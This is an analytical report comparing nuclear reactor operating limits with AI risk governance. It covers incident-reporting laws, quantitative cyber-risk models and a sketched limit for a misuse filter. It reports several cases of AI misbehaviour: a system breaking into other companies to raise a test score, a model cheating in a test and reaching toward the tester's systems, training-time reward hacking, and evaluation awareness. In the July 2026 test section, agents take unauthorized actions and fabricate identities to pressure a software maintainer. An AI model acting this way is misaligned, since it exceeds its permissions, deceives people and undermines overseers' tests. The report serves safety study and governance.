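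### Deadlines and powers from outside

Several laws now set deadlines for developers, mostly for reporting incidents. The table gives the deadlines in the EU's Code of Practice, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

| Rule | What has happened | Time to report |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
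| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| EU Code | A death | 10 days |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| RAISE Act | Safety incident | 72 hours |

These deadlines run from when the developer learns of the incident or, in New York, determines that one has occurred. They are as precise as any time limit in a reactor license, though generally longer. A reactor owner has one hour to tell the NRC that its operators departed from the license in an emergency. The European deadlines also depend on the kind of harm, and are shorter for a disabled power grid than for a death.

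None of these lists includes reaching a capability threshold. California does require the largest developers to send summaries to the state, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. But Anthropic announced in a document written for investors that it had met its research threshold.

SB 53 also gives some legal force to developers' own policies. A large developer that breaks its published framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. It can still rewrite the framework, but must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change.

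The European Commission has stronger powers. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An order to withdraw a model from Europe would be the closest thing in AI to an NRC shutdown order. But no threshold leads automatically to a withdrawal, so the Commission would have to decide case by case. A withdrawal also would not stop a company outside Europe from using the model for its own research, which is the danger that Anthropic's research threshold addresses.

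The U.S. federal government relies on a voluntary agreement. Under the White House accord of September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, Reuters reported in December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. A company that misses these deadlines would break its promise to the president, but it would not be breaking the law.

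### The reactor sequence, step by step

When a reactor fails to meet an LCO, the crew looks up an action that the license fixed in advance. Both AI companies had something similar in 2025. They had written down which safeguards a model would need at the next level and had them ready. For the research threshold, Anthropic had plans but no fixed action to bring the pace back down. It has since paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. This resembles an LCO more closely because it ties an activity to the state of a safeguard. But Anthropic decided on the pause at the time instead of setting it in advance, and there is no public figure for how good the filters must become.

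The next step, a deadline for acting, is almost entirely missing. None of the four episodes had the equivalent of a completion time. The six weeks and the 14 days are minimum waits before a company may go ahead, and they don't limit how long it may continue with a known weakness. If METR is right about July, Anthropic's research went on for almost four months after plausibly crossing the threshold, and no rule set a deadline for the company to act.

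If a reactor crew cannot restore a limiting condition in the time allowed, the default is to shut down the reactor. Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar default for models whose safeguards were not ready, but the company has since dropped that default. OpenAI's framework still requires adequate safeguards before the release of a model at the High level, and at the Critical level it can require a halt to development.

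Reporting is the nuclear step that AI law follows most closely, but only for incidents. AI has no equivalent of the last step, outside permission to resume. After exceeding a safety limit, a reactor owner needs authorization from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to restart. The people who imposed each AI restriction can lift it without showing anyone that the original problem is fixed.

### Rules that changed as the thresholds approached

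Anthropic has loosened its policy more than once shortly before the affected part would have applied. On May 14, 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as employees with lasting access to the systems that process the weights. Such insiders may be the hardest thieves to stop. Without the change, Anthropic would have had to meet the wider standard within days.

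The February 2026 change was much larger. As GovAI recounts, Anthropic had originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The third version of the policy dropped that promise. That same month, the company admitted it was getting harder to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the research threshold.

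Anthropic's main reason for the change was competition. Holden Karnofsky, who joined the company after it made the original promises, argued that relying on specific commitments had been a mistake and that ambitious goals would work better. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz treats the change as a question of trust and asks how far the company broke its word.

The competitive argument is serious, but it applied equally in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise and its rivals were already racing. By 2026, however, keeping the promise might soon have required a large sacrifice. The later delay of pretraining complicates this explanation, because Anthropic then did alone, and at some sacrifice, a limited version of what it had said it could no longer promise to do.

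OpenAI's April 2025 framework had an exception for dangerous releases by rivals, but the company still applied the safeguards three months later, when it first treated a model as High. In August 2026, when its models were approaching the Critical level for cyberattacks, OpenAI announced that it would replace the framework because the old document no longer fitted its systems. That explanation may well be true, and the replacement could be stricter.

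The timing alone does not prove bad faith. Reactor owners also tend to question a limit when they are about to reach it, and Dominion received its amendment for Millstone on the day it expected the water to become too warm. But Dominion first had to convince the NRC with an argument about thermometer errors that the agency's engineers could check. When the water passed the limit two days later, the reactor still had to shut down.

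## Is there a model of AI hazards from which limits could be derived?

Researchers have built quantitative models of some AI risks, mostly for cyberattacks, but nobody has validated one well enough to derive a limit from it. By contrast, the reactor limit on boiling crisis rests on a known cause of damage, quantities that operators can measure, and experiments that connect the two with a known margin of error.

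### Attacks with an AI's help, and harm by the AI itself

For misuse, the mechanism is at least partly known. To hold a company to ransom, a criminal has to get into its network, run malicious code, gain wider access, find valuable files, copy them and encrypt the originals. Security specialists use a catalogue of such steps called MITRE ATT&CK, which groups them under 14 aims. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop with 22 experts, states that biological weapons and loss of control have no equivalent catalogue.

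Some of the variables can also be measured, such as how many hacking tasks an AI system solves. But testers cannot count the people who would attempt an attack if they had better tools, and attackers say little about their failures. When an attack becomes public, the databases that track software flaws typically do not record whether AI was involved.

The weak point is the relation between the test score and the attack. Anthropic's two-day trial of weapons planning measured how well people could plan, but planning is only one step towards a weapon. For most other steps, researchers ask experts what a given score would mean in practice. Researchers then have to use the experts' disagreement as their estimate of error, although the experts could all be wrong in the same direction.

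Harmful action by the model itself is harder to analyze at every stage. Its causes are disputed and probably varied. A model might acquire harmful aims in training, or it might pursue an assigned goal by forbidden means, as OpenAI's system did when it broke into other companies to improve a test score. Testers can measure how often a model misbehaves in staged situations. But Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that developers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system would try to escape human control, and it is hard to tell whether training has only taught models to do well on the tests. Nobody can calculate the error of such a test without knowing the model's true tendencies.

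### From a test score to a cost in dollars

The most detailed numerical attempt so far is by Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They built nine risk models, for attackers ranging from amateurs with deceptive emails to state spies. Each model has the same basic form:

expected cost per year = attacking groups × attacks per group per year × chance of success × cost per successful attack

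They begin with a world in which AI gives attackers no useful help. For ransomware attacks on small companies, they assume 10 skilled groups. Three rough calculations of how often each group attacks gave 150, 350 and 400 times a year, and the researchers settled on 200. The chance of success is the product of the chances for the individual steps, such as 65% for spreading through the network and 90% for collecting the data, and comes to 6.4%. A successful attack costs about $0.8 million, most of it for recovery, because only about 30% of victims pay. The result is:

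10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

The researchers could check part of this by scaling the ransoms in their calculation up to the whole ransomware business, which gave about $600 million a year. The analytics company Chainalysis put the actual total for 2024 at $813 million. The two figures agree fairly well, but this checks only the calculation for a world without AI.

To add AI, the researchers used two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws that the AI must detect, exploit or repair. They took scores of 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench as the state of the art in October 2025. They converted each score into the hardest task the AI could complete, then asked how well an attacker with such an AI would do at each step of the attack.

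The remaining figures come from judgment. The team asked 43 cybersecurity experts to take part, and nine agreed. Each gave a best guess and a plausible range for every input, discussed the results with the others, and then estimated again. This procedure, called a Delphi study, required 50 estimates from each expert for the ransomware model. For the other eight risk models, the team had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulate five different experts. The Cybench score in the calculation was also Claude Sonnet 4.5's, so the language model was estimating the danger of its own abilities.

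The language model also estimated the ransomware inputs for comparison. The table uses the model's most likely values, with the number of attacks held at 200. Multiplying most likely values gives only a rough total; Murray and colleagues instead draw thousands of random combinations from the full ranges.

| Input | Without AI | With the AI of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking groups | 10 | 12 (range 3.7 to 58) |
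| Attacks per group per year | 200 (range 75 to 500) | 200 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | About 11% |
| Cost per successful attack | $0.8 million | About $0.9 million |
| Expected cost per year | About $102 million | About $240 million |

The ranges matter more than the total. With 3.7 groups instead of 12, and all else equal, the expected cost would be about $75 million. With 58 groups, it would be nearly $1.2 billion. A government that capped the cost of this kind of attack at $200 million a year could not tell whether the AI of October 2025 exceeded the limit.

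The estimates for single steps are just as uncertain. The chance of getting into the victim's network was put at 66% as the most likely value, within a range of 18% to 93%. For some steps, neither benchmark tests anything very relevant. The researchers linked success in ransom negotiations to Cybench, partly because its cryptography puzzles give some indication of how well the attacker could encrypt the files.

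The result also depends on who makes the estimates. The language model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70%. The human experts estimated a much larger increase in total risk from AI than the model did, in some cases more than ten times as large. One human expert gave a figure that was a third of the starting value for a world without AI, apparently because the expert overlooked that value.

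AI raised the expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in amateur phishing. It lowered the harm in the other two, espionage by states and ransomware against large companies, partly because the language model often gave narrower ranges than the researchers had started with, which removed some of the most expensive outcomes from the average.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They offer the numbers so that experts can see where they disagree, which is an advantage over a phrase like "significantly help". Two people who disagree about whether there are 12 groups or 58 at least know what evidence would settle it.

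### What the workshop found missing

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, is meant to cover biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control as well, but it has been tested most extensively on cyberattacks. Jackson and several colleagues have proposed a different method, which represents attackers, defenses and AI abilities as a network of linked probabilities to determine whether a threat has crossed a set level of risk. It accounts for defenders more fully than Murray's models do, but it cannot easily represent how attackers and defenders react to each other. Another group has adapted the probabilistic risk assessment used for reactors and reports bands of risk instead of single probabilities.

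The workshop report is unusually frank about these methods, given that some of its authors developed them. Jackson and colleagues list several problems that would affect any limit derived from such a model.

The steps of an attack are not independent. An AI that writes good malware is probably also good at hiding it. If two steps each have a 50% chance of success, an attacker completes both 25% of the time when they are independent, but 50% of the time when they always succeed or fail together. A risk model with 10 inputs has 45 pairs of inputs that might be related, and most current risk models treat them all as independent.

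Incomplete coverage is a more serious problem for setting a threshold. A risk model includes only the scenarios its builders chose, so its estimate of total risk is probably too low. That is tolerable when comparing two safeguards, but setting a limit requires an upper bound on the risk, and the experts thought many current methods might provide only a lower bound.

Validation is the hardest problem. Insurers can compare a flood model with records of floods, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened, and near misses are poorly documented. In the meantime, modelers can check whether their conclusions hold under reasonable changes to the inputs and compare several models built on different assumptions. Two models might disagree about the size of a risk and still agree on which safeguard reduces it most. That agreement may be enough to choose the safeguard, but not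 to set a numerical limit.

The report contrasts AI with nuclear power, where engineers can specify and bound the ways a system may fail. This somewhat overstates how well engineers can anticipate reactor failures, since analysts had overlooked important conditions behind both Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. But a reactor has a fixed set of parts and a single purpose, whereas people can use a general AI system for almost anything.

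### Tests as instruments

Even a good risk model would need accurate test scores. Technicians can check a pressure sensor against a test gauge, but AI testers have no comparable standard for checking their scores, and they know of several errors whose size they cannot estimate.

One error is incomplete elicitation, where testers fail to bring out everything the model can do. This always makes the model look less capable than it is, so an engineer would treat it as a bias. A model might also hold back deliberately. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* by the law firm CMS (2026) summarizes findings from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) that models could sometimes underperform strategically when prompted to, but that there was not yet evidence that they did so spontaneously.

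Cheating can push scores the other way. AISI built a monitor to detect it in capability tests, and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. In one cybersecurity test, a setup mistake had made the task impossible. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. The test score would not have measured the model's hacking ability, but the attempt gave considerable evidence of how the model might behave.

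A test also stops being informative when models solve nearly all of it, like a pressure gauge that has reached the top of its scale. The highest level of AI ability in Murray's risk model is a system that can complete the hardest task used from each benchmark, so the risk model produces the same estimate for that system and for one far more capable.

Test awareness is the most troublesome source of error in studies of how a model behaves. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that when AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which is a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The model may behave the same way whether or not it suspects a test, but the testers cannot assume that it does.

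The rule for testing software gives an idea of the cost. Suppose a model behaves well in 10,000 staged situations. If they represent real use, the tester can be 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than about 3 in 10,000 such situations. If the model suspected a test in 96% of them, only 400 runs remain:

3 ÷ 400 = 0.75%

The claim is then 25 times weaker. It may be even weaker, because a model could suspect a test without mentioning it, and the 400 situations that raised no suspicion are unlikely to be a random sample.

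AISI also warns that several properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening. Developers commonly use one AI system to monitor another by reading its actions and the reasoning it writes as it works. If that reasoning became less revealing, the monitor would catch less, and a developer might not notice this from the monitor's reports.

### METR's review of Anthropic's argument

Without a numerical model, a developer can still make a case in words. Anthropic argued in its August 2026 risk report that its models are very unlikely to have severe, hidden misalignment (aims that conflict with what the developer intended) across many situations. It based this on its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models badly, the training these models received, and its tests of their behavior. It added that if such misalignment did exist, safeguards would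 be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

To see how loose these words are, suppose that "very unlikely" means between 1% and 5%, and that safeguards which are "somewhat likely" to work fail between 25% and 45% of the time. The chance that the misalignment exists and the safeguards fail is then somewhere between:

0.01 × 0.25 = 0.25% and 0.05 × 0.45 = 2.25%

The highest value is nine times the lowest, and a reader could reasonably choose other numbers. Anthropic itself lists ways the argument might fail. The models may have stronger hidden abilities than it believes, they may recognize tests more often, and their abilities or tendencies may change suddenly as they grow.

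Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk from Anthropic's models in July had indeed been low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to the safeguards and to the training meant to align the models.

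They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. This seriously weakens the report as a basis for limits, because methods that give a low estimate whether the risk is low or high cannot show that a limit has been reached. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would conclude.

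Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions. METR had more direct access to data for its November assessment of AI research. It had also carried out a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

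Low capability is a sound reason to expect low risk, much as a small reactor is safer because it contains less radioactive material. But a reactor's design fixes that amount, while developers are working to make their models more capable. Each new model therefore weakens the part of the argument that METR found most convincing.

### Borrowed words

Some safety engineers object that AI developers use the vocabulary of safety engineering without its methods. One such term is "safety case", which means a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry has had formal safety cases since 1965. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) finds that safety cases for frontier AI differ from these in important ways.

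Feakins and colleagues mainly criticize the timing of AI safety cases. Engineers develop a safety case along with the system and revise it until the system goes out of service. Safety cases for AI mostly come at the end, when the developer argues that a finished model is safe to release because tests found nothing alarming. Aircraft engines are safe because of decisions made throughout their design, and tests such as firing birds at them are only one part of the evidence. Feakins and colleagues also found an AI safety case that cited test results to support the claim that a system posed no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, but didn't explain why the results supported it.

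A limit needs that missing argument, because a list of passed tests gives an inspector no reason for a rule. Feakins and colleagues still think safety cases could work for AI if developers followed established practice more closely.

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) make the broader accusation that AI companies and safety organizations have redefined terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" (testing a system by attacking it). They argue that claims made in these terms appear to meet established standards, but nobody can verify them. They call this "safety revisionism" and are most worried about its effect on military AI, where they think it lets unreliable systems into service.

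They also ask who should decide how much risk is acceptable. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found the analysis of technological risk, proposed an upper bound for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the accepted risks of daily life, and a much lower target for designers. Starr thought that in a democracy, technical experts should calculate the risk and public institutions should decide how much to accept. At AI companies, the people who build the system also assess it and choose the threshold.

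This criticism seems right about who should decide, since a developer can't learn from a biology test how many deaths society should tolerate. But Khlaaf and Myers West prefer to hold AI to established risk thresholds, which requires someone to calculate the risk. That may be possible for an AI component with one defined job in a weapon or a power station, but nobody can yet do it for a general-purpose model that millions of people use. The nuclear precedent also supports their argument less well than they suggest, because American reactors had numerical limits in their licenses before the NRC published the first large study of their overall accident risk in 1975.

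### Does a missing model rule out a precise limit?

The case against precise limits has four steps:

1. A limit is useful only if there is a reason for choosing its value over another.
2. For a limit on a dangerous ability or tendency, the reason has to be a relation between what testers measure and the harm, with a known error.
3. No such relation exists for catastrophic harm from AI.
4. Any number in such a limit is therefore arbitrary, however exact it looks.

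An upper bound on the hazard might be enough to derive limits, as it was for the glovebox and for emergency cooling before LOFT. Murray and colleagues make one pessimistic assumption of this kind, that attackers have full use of the AI's dangerous abilities despite any safeguards. But the number of attackers and the damage they do have no comparable upper bound, and scenarios that nobody thought of are missing. Cotra thinks the risk of loss of control is hard to bound confidently even over a period of months.

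The best available bound on risk comes from showing that a model cannot complete a step that every route to a catastrophe requires. The developer then does not need to know how many people would try to cause one, but does need to be sure that the step is necessary and that the tests would have revealed the ability. This bound supports a decision to release a weak model, but it helps little with strong models, which are the ones that need limits.

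Experiments are more promising for modelling the risks of misuse. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that by December 2025 AISI had studied more than 30 frontier systems, including their abilities in chemistry, biology and cybersecurity. Researchers can also give some volunteers an AI system, withhold it from others and compare the results. Jackson and colleagues recommend using such trials to check individual steps of a risk model, even though nobody can test the whole chain of steps.

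A trial has to be large to detect a change in something rare. Suppose 5 of 100 volunteers complete a difficult laboratory task without AI and 10 of another 100 complete it with AI. The success rate has doubled, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −2 to +12 percentage points, so the trial has not shown that the AI helped. Trials also cannot reproduce every attacker, such as a state's best hackers working against real targets, and they cannot measure the help from a model that does not exist yet.

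A developer can easily test a model's own conduct by running the same model through thousands of staged situations, which no reactor owner could do with a broken pipe. Unlike a pipe, though, a model may recognize the test and behave differently than it would in a real situation.

The remaining reply is that risk models will improve. This is quite likely for common cyberattacks, because ransomware gangs attack often enough for researchers to make a forecast, wait a year and compare it with what happened, although they would have to separate AI's effect from everything else that changed. A risk model that predicted such attacks well could support a limit on how much an AI may help with them. It would provide much less information about an attack on a power grid, and almost none about a pandemic.

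There is also less time to validate a model of AI risk than there was for reactor models. The NRC took about 15 years to allow realistic models of emergency cooling, and the underlying physics stayed the same throughout. The workshop's experts generally wanted to revise a risk model whenever its evidence changes substantially, such as when a developer releases a much more capable system. At the present rate of releases, an AI risk model could need revising before anyone had collected enough outcomes to validate it.

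## Which precise limits can be written for AI without such a model?

The most practical precise limits for AI are limits on the state of safeguards, because a developer can tell whether its misuse filter is running without knowing how many people would build a weapon if the filter stopped. It can also check who has access to a model, or whether a test network is cut off from the internet. Many LCOs also limit the state of safeguards, but reactor designers knew from the accident analysis how many working pumps were enough, and an AI developer has no such analysis.

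### What researchers have proposed

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) pairs two kinds of measurement. A key risk indicator is a measurable sign of danger, such as a test score. A key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work, such as how many times a month users get around them. When the risk indicator reaches a preset value, the control indicator must meet its own preset value. If it can't, the developer must pause development until the safeguards are good enough.

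A third number, the amount of risk that society will accept, links these two, and fixing any two of the three determines the other. In a fictional example, a model that scores 60% on the Cybench hacking puzzles needs cybersecurity level 3 on a published scale to keep the yearly risk of $500 million in damage below 1%. Campos and colleagues concede that such links are still hard to establish, so although an auditor could check whether a company had reached level 3, nobody could yet show that this level would keep the risk below 1%.

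Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, don't use probabilities. They analyze a generic developer whose engineers use an AI agent to write code. They list the states the developer must never be in and turn each one into a requirement. In one such state, the safeguards no longer match what the model can do. The developer must therefore keep the safeguards matched to the model and, if they fall behind, detect this and either strengthen them or restrict the model to work they can cover.

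This is close to an LCO with a required action, but it has no completion time. Timing matters a great deal in their analysis because a correct order to stop an agent can still come too late. Anthropic and OpenAI both describe monitoring that reviews an agent's work after the session ends, so a warning may arrive when the new code is already in use. Carlucci and colleagues also found that the published frameworks name someone who can expand a model's use but nobody who can cut it back. An LCO for AI would have to name someone who can cut it back.

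Another approach is to claim that a system is safe only within a stated operating envelope. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes such claims in its catalogue of safety arguments. If the system leaves the envelope, the claim no longer holds and the system should move to a safe state.

Envelopes are most exact where an AI controls physical equipment. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposal for laboratories run by AI, gives each limit a function *h* that stays at zero or above while the equipment is within the limit. For a maximum temperature of 80°C, *h* could be 80 minus the actual temperature. The laboratory is in its safe region when every function is at least zero. In *Autonomous Quantum Measurement with Agentic AI* (2026), ordinary software checks a laboratory agent's plans against numerical ceilings before they are carried out.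 The software also tries to switch off the electrical source if there is a fault.

These limits can be as precise as a reactor's because instruments can measure temperature and engineers know what it damages. Nobody can write a similar function for how much a model would help someone build a weapon. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* expresses the "safe operating limit" of the SAIOP proposal as C ≤ C_max, where C is a system's capability, and would forbid building any system above it. The paper gives no value for C_max, so nobody could check compliance.

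A developer can set exact limits on an agent's permissions by listing the addresses it may contact and the commands it may run, and by capping the money it may spend. An engineer can check each limit without knowing what the agent would do if it had more freedom.

### An LCO for a misuse filter

Suppose a developer runs a model on its own computers and relies on a filter to block requests for help with biological weapons. The table sketches an LCO for the filter, with invented numbers. "Measured" numbers are ones the developer would observe on its own system, and "derived" numbers follow from another number or from the developer's argument that the model is safe to release. The other numbers are judgments.

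| Part | Requirement | Where the numbers come from |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | The filter screens 100% of conversations and misses no more than 1% of dangerous requests | 100%: derived from the safety argument. 1%: judged |
| Applicability | Outside users have access, and the developer cannot show that the model is below its weapons threshold | No number |
| Test 1 | Every hour, compare the number of conversations served with the number screened | Judged |
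| Test 2 | Every 24 hours, and after any change to the model or filter, send 1,000 dangerous requests; no more than 4 may get through | 24 hours and 1,000: judged. 4: derived from the 1% |
| Test 3 | Every 30 days, outside testers try new ways around the filter | Judged |
| Action A: the filter fails test 2, or someone finds a way around it | Within 1 hour, refuse all requests on the affected subject; within 24 hours, repair the filter and pass test 2 | 1 hour: judged. 24 hours: derived from a judged allowance |
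| Action B: some conversations go unscreened | Stop serving them within 15 minutes | Measured in a drill |
| Action C: a test is overdue | Complete it within a quarter of its normal interval | Judged, borrowed from reactor practice |
| Default: an action is late, or no listed action fits | Withdraw the model from outside users within 1 hour | Measured in a drill |

The filter would count as operable only if the alerts that warn staff of a problem also worked. Access could resume once the filter had passed its tests.

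The test allows four misses in 1,000 dangerous requests because a filter that missed 1% of them would let through 10 on average, and four or fewer only about 3% of the time. A filter that passes therefore probably misses fewer than 1%. By the rule for testing software, 300 requests without a miss would support almost the same claim. But a filter that missed only 0.1% of requests, ten times better than necessary, would still fail that shorter test about a quarter of the time. It would fail the longer one about once in 270 days, which makes automatic consequences much easier to accept.

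The default works only while the developer controls the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites researchers who removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 with less than $200 worth of computing. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot repair a filter on other people's copies or withdraw those copies. The developer would therefore have to meet every condition before release, with no repair period afterwards.

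A daily test also gives staff a reason to tune the filter to the test. If the test uses the same 1,000 requests every day, the filter could learn to recognize them and still miss requests phrased differently. Someone outside the filter team should regularly write new requests and keep them secret. The monthly attempts by outsiders would also help show whether the daily score still reflected how well the filter works.

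Slow decline is harder to notice. Carlucci and colleagues describe how staff might remove alerts that never catch anything, grant one exception after another, and review more code with the same number of people. Each decision may be reasonable, but together they weaken every safeguard. The researchers recommend tracking figures such as the number and age of exceptions and the time from alert to response. They would give an auditor the full data and publish only summaries, because the details could help an attacker.

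### A filter that was never good enough

A developer could comply with this LCO every day and still provide poor protection. If a filter misses 1% of dangerous requests and each attempt is independent, someone who rephrases the same question 100 times will get through at least once with a probability of:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If the developer suspended an account after five blocked attempts, the chance would fall to about 5% per account. This suggests adding a second condition that covers account suspensions. But a determined attacker can open more accounts, so the developer would need to estimate how many.

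The LCO can keep the filter as good as the developer said it would be, but it cannot show that this is good enough, because the 1% figure does not come from an analysis of how attacks succeed. Managers who treated compliance as proof of safety would repeat the mistake that Davis-Besse's staff and inspectors made with the leakage limit. The developer should therefore publish its reasons for each number, as reactor owners do in the Bases, and say which numbers are guesses.

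Carlucci and colleagues refuse to rank the dangers they identify, because estimates made from public information would give "a false impression of quantitative grounding". That is a good reason not to invent a frequency of catastrophe, but a weaker objection to guessing a deadline for repairing a filter, since the deadline implies nothing about how dangerous the model is. Experience can also correct such a deadline. If engineers nearly always finish a repair in two hours, a 24-hour limit is too generous. An error in a capability threshold, however, may not show until it is too late.

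### How long may the filter stay broken?

The reactor formula for allowed time, adapted to the filter, would be:

time in days = 365 × allowed added probability of a catastrophe ÷ added frequency per year without the filter

A government could choose the allowed probability, but it would also need the added frequency, which depends on how many people would attempt an attack during the outage and how much the unfiltered model would help them. If the government used the NRC's figure for core damage, 1 in 100,000, the outage could last 53 minutes if the lack of a filter added one catastrophe every ten years, or 36.5 days if it added one every 10,000 years. Nobody has the evidence to choose between these two frequencies.

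The developer can set a cruder limit from its own records, based on exposure instead of risk:

time in hours = dangerous requests it is willing to answer ÷ dangerous requests answered per hour

Suppose the filter normally blocks ten dangerous requests an hour. If it misses a tenth of them, one gets through every hour, and if it stops completely, all ten do. With an allowance of 24 answered requests, the developer would have 24 hours to repair the partial failure and 2.4 hours to repair the complete one. The developer measures the hourly rate and calculates the repair times, but the allowance of 24 is a judgment. Like the reactor guidance of 1974, this method allows less time when less protection remains. It could allow far too much time if news of the failure attracted more attackers.

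The table sets a stricter limit for unscreened conversations than this calculation does, because the developer has little reason to wait. An abrupt reactor shutdown can endanger the grid. Switching off a chatbot inconveniences its users and could harm some who depend on it, but it does not make the model more dangerous. The software could even refuse to answer whenever the filter did not respond, so no one would have to meet a deadline.

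### Stopping when a forecast is wrong

LCO 3.1.2 tests whether a reactor core behaves as its designers predicted, and an AI developer could write a similar condition for its own forecasts. Before training a model, the developer would record the score it expected on each of a few tests of dangerous abilities, and an allowed range around that score. It would test the model at fixed points during training. If a score fell outside its range, the developer would stop scaling up the model until it had explained the difference, revised the forecast and satisfied a reviewer from outside the training team.

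The width of the band could come from the developer's record. Suppose ten earlier forecasts were right on average, with errors that follow a bell curve and have a standard deviation *s* of 4 percentage points. A band that should contain 95% of new results is:

± 2.26 × *s* × √(1 + 1/10) ≈ ± 9.5 points

The multiplier is as high as 2.26 because there are few past forecasts. With a hundred forecasts and the same scatter, the band would narrow to about 8 points either way. If the developer forecast a score of 40% and the model got 52%, scaling would stop. It would also stop at 28%, since a surprisingly low score could mean the test was broken or the model was holding back.

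The developer would have to choose a small number of tests, because with 20 independent tests and a 95% band for each, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64% even if all the forecasts were sound.

A reactor can stay at power while its owner resolves a mismatch. An AI developer should stop scaling before resolving one because, unlike a reactor at constant power, a model in training may become more capable every day.

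This condition requires no knowledge of how a capability leads to harm, so a model that became exactly as dangerous as its developer predicted would pass. It could also reward bad forecasting, because a developer with a poor record would get a wider band. To prevent this, a regulator could set a maximum width for everyone, just as the NRC's 1% applies to every plant, but it would have to choose that maximum by judgment.

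Developers already have parts of such a system. Campos and colleagues recommend using scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and training, to predict which thresholds it will reach, then testing those predictions. They recommend repeating the tests after set increases in computation and at fixed time intervals. But in their framework, development stops when safeguards fall short of the required level, and a wrong prediction alone does not stop it.

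Anthropic has also interrupted training after unexpected behavior. In February 2026, while training Claude Mythos Preview, its staff noticed that the model was finding ways to earn rewards without doing the assigned tasks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier version of the model. In April, it froze changes to its training environments (the simulated tasks from which models learn) for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use as faulty and required each repaired one to pass a new review before it could return. This condition for return is much like a reactor's, but Anthropic had set no band in advance and stopped because of what its staff noticed.

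### The British test of July 2026

In July 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. It switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks and gave the models internet access to measure what they could do with the resources of a human attacker. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), AI agents took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created false identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm.

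The table shows the state of four safeguards during the test.

| Safeguard | State |
|---|---|
| Developers' filters against cyberattacks | Off, on purpose |
| Isolation from the internet | None, on purpose |
| Live monitoring that can stop a run | None built for the test |
| Isolation from AISI's other systems | Working |

An LCO could have required the test to have either no internet connection or a live monitor that can end a run whenever the filters are off. The July test met neither condition, so under this rule it could not have started. Writing the rule would not have required predicting that a model would invent people to deceive a programmer. AISI did not anticipate this, and its probability would have been very hard to estimate beforehand.

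A completion time would have mattered less. The agents acted between July 25 and July 28, when AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic. Staff ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, but the behavior may have gone unnoticed for up to three days before that.

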